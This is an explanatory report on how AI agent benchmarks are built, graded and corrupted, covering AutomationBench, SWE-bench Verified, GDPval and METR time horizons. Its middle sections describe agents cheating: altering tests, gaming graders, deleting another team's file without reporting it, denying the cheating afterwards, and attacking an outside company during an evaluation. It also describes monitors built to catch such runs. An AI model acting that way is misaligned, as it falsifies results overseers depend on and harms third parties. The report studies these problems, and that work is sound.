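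AutomationBench scores have risen fastest. The best overall result in April 2026 was 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models now lead in five of the six functions, with 68% in marketing and operations, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads the sixth, human resources, with 43.3%.

Zapier ranks each model in each function by its best-scoring effort setting, so a model's scores in different functions may not come from the same agent. Gemini 4 Neon leads sales at extra-high effort, finance at medium and operations at low. Choosing the best of several settings also tends to inflate scores, because a setting can come out ahead partly by chance. The lead in sales, 58.97% to 58.12%, is about one task.

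A score listed under one model can include work done by another. Zapier lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, but Fable's safety filter blocked steps in 260 of the 657 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed those steps instead.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues examined how far scores on such benchmarks could be trusted. Task validity and outcome validity are both "if and only if" conditions, so each can fail in two ways.

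| Fault | Condition broken | Effect on scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can succeed without the ability | Task validity | Too high | Doing nothing succeeds on τ-bench tasks where the customer's request is forbidden |
| An able agent can't succeed | Task validity | Too low | Some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks allowed too little time or memory |
| The grader passes wrong work | Outcome validity | Too high | KernelBench tested code on too narrow a range of inputs |
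| The grader fails correct work | Outcome validity | Too low | A SWE-bench Verified test needs a function name that the instruction never gives |

Their checklist turns the conditions into practical steps. To protect task validity, a benchmark should state which versions of its tools it uses, stop a run if an outside service fails, remove anything left by earlier attempts, and prevent the agent from accessing the answers. It should also include an automatic solver, for the same purpose as Terminal-Bench's reference solutions. Developers should also check early trials for odd patterns. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents pass only the hard tasks.

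The checks for outcome validity depend on the grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right words must handle negation and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A grader that tests code must try unusual inputs. A grader that compares final states should accept every state a correct solution could produce and check for changes the agent had no reason to make. The final items cover reporting, such as disclosing known faults, giving statistical uncertainty and comparing scores with simple baselines.

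Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular open-source benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and none met every reporting standard. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design.

Their figures measure the damage in different ways. Some show how far an agent could have raised its score. For example, the do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, though it would have passed only 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as overestimation, but it can't be subtracted from a real agent's score, since the agent built on GPT-4o scored less than that in total. Similarly, an agent could have scored 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, without solving anything, because it could alter the tests.

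Rechecks of two benchmarks found that their grading had overstated success rates. KernelBench tests whether models can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader varied the input values but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. When researchers re-examined existing kernels, they found that the benchmark had overstated the success rate by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, faulty text matching and an unchecked model judge raised the success rate by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

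Zhu and colleagues repaired flaws in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader treated a command's appearance in a database log as proof that the database had executed it. Correcting this removed about 33 points of overestimation. The researchers also noticed that every agent kept passing another part of the benchmark, and found an open connection that served as a shortcut. Closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

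Scores can also be too low. In OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the real websites they relied on had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Those 13 tasks are 28% of the section, so the agent would have lost that much only if it could have passed all of them when they worked. The estimate therefore looks more like an upper limit than a typical loss.

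### Repairing Terminal-Bench

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1, which repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine depended on material from the internet that had since changed. Eight had limits on time, memory or other resources that stopped at least one valid solution from finishing reliably. In the rest, the instructions and the tests didn't match. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required another database system's dialect. Many of the corrections began as user reports, and the Chinese AI company Z.AI contributed to 11 of them.

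Snorkel AI compared 14 pairings of a model and a harness on both versions. Twelve scored higher after the repairs, and the average gain was 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained the most, going from 58.0% to 70.1%.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents barely changed after the repairs, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two orders. This suggests that the old scores can separate strong agents from weak ones, but they are less reliable for close comparisons. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 76.0% to 73.3% before the repairs and trailed it by 77.3% to 79.1% afterwards. Opus 4.6 scored higher in the reference harness than in Claude Code before the repairs, and lower afterwards. Chance may explain part of these small changes, but a customer choosing between two leading products would have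 drawn a conclusion from the old scores that the new ones don't support.

Faulty tasks also waste money. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) used in failed attempts at the 28 tasks had gone into work that was confirmed solvable in version 2.1. The maintainers now check tasks continuously with automated checks and a model judge.

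### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding ability. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

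OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one task's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the instruction never mentions, so repairs that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests covered extra work that the instruction never described. One such task came from a programmer's change that fixed three faults, but the instruction mentions only one.

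Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the maximum legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it examined because o3 had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, accepting incorrect solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair and that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

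OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One needed a setting, edit_only, that the instruction never asks for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software gained this setting in about version 4.1, which suggests that its training data included the release notes.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce exact details of at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's wording and solution when given little more than the task's identifier.

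OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting the score and urged other companies to do the same. The conclusion seems right for scores near 80%. The audit gives less reason to dismiss older, larger differences, such as 30% versus 70%, because it doesn't show how many ordinary passes came from memory. Epoch AI still has a *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks that work on its own machines.

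OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro for now. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of contamination on it, and none could recite a complete solution. Pro's public tasks could also become contaminated over time.

### Passing without doing the work

The faults described so far are mistakes that affect any agent, but agents can also exploit a benchmark's weaknesses, and training may encourage this. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. NIST notes that a model trained this way can settle on an unintended solution if that solution earns a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

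NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both contamination and grader gaming in its own agent tests. In grader gaming, an agent passes the checks without doing the task.

Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A larger study by the security company Dreadnode, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), reviewed every transcript from 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 security tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating.

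NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its records for Cybench, another security benchmark. Dreadnode's headline figure of 37.1% is higher partly because it is a share of passes rather than of all records. But cheated passes still made up about 15% of all Dreadnode's attempts, some fifty times NIST's rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming test. A model's rate of cheating on one test evidently doesn't carry over to others.

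The security company Gray Swan has tried to make cheating rates comparable by running many models through the same scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 private scenarios, and the rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

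| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the rates are imprecise. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its order relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but the gap to Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for the margin of error to explain. Newer models also do better than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

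Gray Swan's rates include misconduct other than attempts to fool a grader. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Such conduct wouldn't necessarily raise a benchmark score, so readers can't use these rates to correct results on Terminal-Bench or AutomationBench. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

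Cheating can also extend beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked an outside company. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the incident.

### Instructions, process checks and transcripts

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis compared ordinary instructions with a request to solve the task legitimately, and with a stricter version that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted towards the testing system itself. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this is weak evidence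 that warnings can backfire. The 1,518 attempts covered 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions, with one attempt for each combination. Each model therefore had only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, and one or two more cheated runs could be luck.

Better checks on the outcome prevent some cheating. AutomationBench's negative checks are meant partly to catch an agent that emails the whole company hoping to reach the right person. They work because an unwanted email remains in the company's records. But reading a file that the agent should have left alone may not change the final state, in which case the grader can't distinguish that attempt from an honest one.

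For such cases, a benchmark needs process checks, which examine what the agent did along the way. These are safest when they forbid specific acts, such as altering the tests. A check that prescribes the steps would fail an agent that found another legitimate route, as the test that required get_annotation did. The tester also has to decide in advance what is forbidden, because reviewers may otherwise disagree about whether an unexpected solution was cheating. The AI Security Institute counts an attempt as cheating if the agent leaves the permitted scope of the task or does something that the rules explicitly prohibit.

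Reviewing transcripts catches more than checking for a fixed list of forbidden acts, because a reader can follow what the agent was trying to do. Asking the agent afterwards is no substitute, since Constantin reports that most models in the institute's tests would not admit to cheating. The number and length of transcripts make review difficult. Five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks produce 445 transcripts for one model, and a single transcript may contain hundreds of steps.

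Testers therefore use models to check for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human reviewers on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking. Adding held-out tests, which cost less to run, improved detection only slightly. There is less evidence on ambiguous cases. The AI Security Institute revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and still treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

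How much a tester can rely on a monitor also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheated runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 8 of them and about 20 honest runs, so most of its flags are wrong. If 300 do, it flags 240 of them and 14 honest runs, so nearly all its flags are correct. For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, someone would have to read every flagged transcript before cancelling a pass.

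Even when a review is accurate, the tester has to decide how to score the cheated passes. Kouremetis counts them as failures, which gives the 26.1%. Excluding those attempts would give about 31%. If cheating had been impossible, the pass rate would have been somewhere between 26.1% and 41.5%, because an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Only a rerun with the shortcut closed would narrow that range.

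## Professional work graded by people and rubrics

Much professional work has no single right answer. A program can check whether an agent marked a deal as won, but not whether a memo is convincing or a logo suits the client. Benchmarks of such work therefore rely on human experts, lists of criteria or other models for grading, and the same output can get very different scores depending on the method.

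### One batch of reports, several scores

Suppose a consultancy tests Model X on 20 tasks that its staff have already done. In one, Model X has to read the accounts of twelve shops and write a memo recommending which to close. The consultancy grades the results in two ways.

In a blind pairwise comparison, an expert reads the brief and two unlabelled memos, one by Model X and one by a member of staff, and picks the better one or declares a tie. With a rubric, the grader marks whether the memo meets each criterion, such as "includes the cost of redundancies". Each task here has ten criteria.

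| Tasks | Criteria that Model X met | Expert's verdict on Model X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 2 wins |
| 14 | 9 of 10 | 5 wins, 3 ties, 6 losses |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 4 losses |

Model X met 170 of the 200 criteria, so its mean rubric score is 85%. It met every criterion on only two tasks, which gives an all-criteria score of 10%. Its win rate is 35%, or 50% if ties count.

The mean score measures how much of the requested work Model X did. It counts a missing page number as heavily as a missing redundancy cost, although the missing cost could reverse the recommendation, so some benchmarks weight their criteria. According to *ShellBench* (2026), one called MKA has 14,284 weighted criteria for 200 tasks, about 71 per task. The all-criteria score is the share of memos the consultancy could use without correcting any fault the rubric covers. The win rate is how often an expert prefers Model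 X's memo to a colleague's. A memo that meets nine criteria out of ten can win because staff make mistakes too, or lose because the colleague noticed something important that the rubric left out.

Pairwise results can also be converted into Elo ratings. If one competitor's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Model X's seven wins and three ties give it 8.5 out of 20, which puts it about 53 points below the staff. Elo can rank models whose work no grader has compared directly, but a rating only has meaning relative to the other competitors, so if they are all models, the top one may still produce work that no client would accept.

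### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task received an average of five human reviews.

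The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly from past projects bought from freelancers, including the brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects include product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. An agent completes a project if human evaluators judge that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects completed.

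*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns projects that had taken experts days or weeks into tasks that scripts can mostly grade. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score at all. In a machining task, for example, a cutting path that would make the tool collide with something scores zero, however precise the rest is. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the expert's. The researchers rejected tasks that could only be graded by asking a model whether the result looked right. When grading does require a model, for instance to check a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

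AA-Briefcase simulates four multi-week company projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time for a professional | Main graders |
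|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 public | Mean 8.6 hours, median 4 | Experts, by blind comparison |
| Remote Labor Index | 240, of which 10 public | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Three people per project |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, of which 150 public | Days or weeks | Scripts |
| AA-Briefcase | 91, all private | Parts of projects lasting several weeks | Model judges, by rubric and comparison |

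The GDPval paper's text gives an average of seven hours per task, which is lower than the mean in its tables. The median is more informative than either figure because a few very long tasks (one took 605 hours) raise the mean.

GDPx is the newest of these tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched it on November 2, 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built it with 14 specialised data companies to cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research.

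### Results

The same models scored very differently on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on GDPval's public tasks but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval result, 47.6% counting ties, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus.

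Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and experts judged 89% of its prompts to be well specified. The freelance projects are longer and often need design or video software. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at audio, images, writing and data visualisation.

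Losing a GDPval comparison is often less serious than having a freelance job rejected. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

A high win rate doesn't guarantee a large saving in time. GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster, in about 4.5 minutes. But an expert needs about 109 minutes to review the output and, if it isn't good enough, has to do the job from scratch. With a 39% win rate, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. A win rate of 80% would cut the total to about 194 minutes, more than half of it spent on review. This calculation leaves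 out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Automation rates rose quickly over the following months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest rate as of July 2026. These rates correspond to 15, 20 and 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for Manus.

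The harness improved over the same period, so the gains don't come from newer models alone. Agents now have a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back for revision until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The announcement gives no result for an older model in the new harness, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from the models. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was also measured with unequal budgets. Fable 5 had $150 per project, while the other two models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The center chose these budgets so that few projects would run out of money.

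Agents' Last Exam shows that mean scores can be much higher than all-criteria scores. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had a mean score of 64.7% on the easiest of three tiers but earned full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, its mean was 11.2% and it earned full marks on none. Across all the model and harness combinations that Sun and colleagues tested, the average rate of full marks on this tier was below 1%. That average covers only 38 of the hardest tasks. Across all the benchmark's public tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned full marks on 24%.

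In AA-Briefcase's launch results from June 18, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three out of 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models most often missed relevant files or submitted nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked requirements, including some hidden in the source files. Strong models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files.

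Fable 5 has since lost its lead. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. The 30-point gap between first and third corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons, and the margins of error for the top two overlap. These ratings combine rubric results with pairwise judgements of analysis and presentation, so they don't measure how many tasks the new leaders completed without a fault.

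The best model on GDPx scored 12% in November 2026. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those parts of the test can't yet distinguish between them. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

### How far graders agree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues give full credit when two graders reach the same verdict and half credit when only one declares a tie. Two graders who chose at random between a win, a tie and a loss would score 56%. The experts' agreement is therefore modest, but each model's average is more reliable than any one verdict because it draws on nine comparisons per task.

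The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement, 94.4%, but evaluators rejected almost everything, so this figure is weak evidence of agreement on difficult cases. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. Comparisons between two agents' work are a better test because the outcome is less predictable. In these comparisons, evaluators chose among three verdicts and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as agents' work improves.

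These comparisons also make better use of the data when most agents fail. The best and worst automation rates in 2025, 2.5% and 0.8%, differ by only four projects. Elo uses every project, since evaluators can judge which of two failures came closer to success. But its ratings are less reliable as absolute measures. Manus's rating of 509, against 1,000 for the human professionals, implies that it would match or beat them on about 5.6% of projects, more than twice its actual rate. Such mismatches can arise because each competitor has a single rating that must fit all its comparisons.

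Graders can also be biased if they know who did the work. GDPval's comparisons are meant to be blind, but a model's style can identify it, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's because they use it as the reference. This could make them harsher on the agent's work, though the reference also helps them see what the client wanted.

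Model judges are cheaper than experts, who took more than an hour per comparison on GDPval. OpenAI's judge, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time. That is only five points below the experts' agreement with each other, but only ten points above random choice. The judge agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. RAND, a US research organisation, lists bias and poor agreement with experts among the problems of existing model judges on tasks scored by rubric.

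Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this bias by using judge models from three companies. However, only one judge decides each verdict, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the same judge always marks a given criterion. This makes scores easier to compare across models, but each verdict still carries the bias of the judge that made it. If each judge favours its own company's models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all benefit a little, while Meta and Alibaba would not. Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval also compares models with each other instead of with a human professional, so its ratings don't show how close a model comes to human quality.

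### Work that looks finished

Model judges may become less reliable as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its acceptance threshold on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched that of the human graders, then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human graders | Model judge |
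|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models still correlated closely with the human ranking (0.90), so the judge can help researchers track relative progress. But a company that used its scores to decide which work to give the models would get only a third to a half of the usable results it expected.

One project shows how such mistakes can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that a model judge is prone to miss such fakes because it has the same trouble operating professional software as the agent it grades.

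Human experts respond to appearance too. On GDPval, GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude Opus 4.1 was better at formatting and slide layout, and Opus had the higher overall score. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting and look at its pages before submitting, its win rate rose by five points. Clients value good presentation, but a reader who cares mainly about accuracy would want presentation scored separately. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately.

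Rubrics can also miss false statements when the judge cannot check the work against its sources. AA-Briefcase's judge is given the submitted work but not the sources it cites, and is told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation could therefore pass unless another criterion tests the fact behind it. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey compares the work with the source documents, and a serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion.

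### Occupations or economic value

Kan and colleagues argue against choosing tasks by occupation or share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn a high return, so their benchmark, GDPx, tests those fields and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is narrower. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and each takes a professional an hour or two.

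This approach is useful for an investor or a company in one of the chosen fields. But it depends on a forecast of which fields will make money, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well a model would perform in the rest of the economy.

Choosing tasks by occupation broadens coverage but doesn't make the tasks representative. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each occupation, however many people work in it, and covers 208 of the 1,470 work tasks in the US government's occupational database. It leaves out work that depends on conversation, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their length and left it to work out the missing context. Many real assignments are similarly vague, so the standard scores probably overstate how well models would handle them.

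Sun and colleagues calculate that GDPval covers 16 of 55 fields of digital work, the Remote Labor Index covers 14, and Agents' Last Exam covers all 55. But they drew up the list of fields themselves, and Agents' Last Exam has only a few tasks in some fields. They also chose tasks for it that take experts a long time, which excludes the short, routine jobs that fill much of a working day.

The Remote Labor Index has the strongest case for being representative of a real market, because its projects take about as long as jobs randomly sampled from the freelance platform Upwork. But that market is a small part of the economy, and the index excludes jobs that need teamwork or contact with the client. None of these tests samples tasks by how often people across the economy do them, so a score of 50% wouldn't mean that a model could do half of all work.

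### GDPval with new tasks

GDPval's 220 public tasks have been available since 2025, which leaves them open to contamination. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, has extended the benchmark with a held-out set. Mercor's undated leaderboard lists scores for five models on both versions.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
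| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out ones. This could mean that the other four models benefited more from exposure to the public tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest in that explanation because it makes private test data look more valuable.

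The new tasks could also be harder, which would lower every model's score even without contamination. Greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5's score dropped only about half as much as the others, but the new tasks might call for skills in which it is stronger. GDPval's experts rated the difficulty of each public task from 1 to 5. If experts rated Mercor's tasks on the same scale, comparing equally difficult tasks would show how much of the drop difficulty doesn't explain.

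## Task length measured in human time

GDPval's designers recorded how long each task took a professional, but they don't use that time to score models. METR, a research non-profit, bases its measure on human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Unlike a percentage, a horizon in hours has no fixed maximum, and readers can understand it without knowing the tasks. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to build support for a slowdown in AI development.

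### From human times to a horizon

The current public suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It combines 66 very short tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five research-engineering projects from RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has clear instructions and a program that grades the result.

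METR first times paid professionals as they do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the original 2025 study, they could earn more for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

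METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. About 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

METR then runs an agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and records each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

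p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β). METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

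In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so β = ln 4 / log₂(720/70), or about 0.41. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.59 but gives the same predictions.) For a four-hour task, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.41 × (log₂ 12 − log₂ 4))), or 66%.

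| Task length in human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so METR has no data on the part of this curve below about 37%.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

In a later list of clarifications for METR, one of the original study's main authors defined time horizon as "the amount of serial human labor [AIs] can replace" with a 50% success rate, not "the length of time AIs can work independently". Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three. But an agent that runs unattended for 12 hours may have done only an hour's worth of human work.

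The word "serial" excludes work that people could easily divide. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the agent must remember what it has tried.

A model's repeated attempts at a task near its 50% horizon agree more often than coin tosses would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve. In the terms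 used earlier for pass^k, most models are closer to the steady agent than the erratic one. Tasks of equal length therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a given model.

People therefore can't delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon. The METR author notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. The fitted curve would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 19 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. The author estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

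Doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to resolve.

### The trend and its revisions

METR originally found, in March 2025, that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

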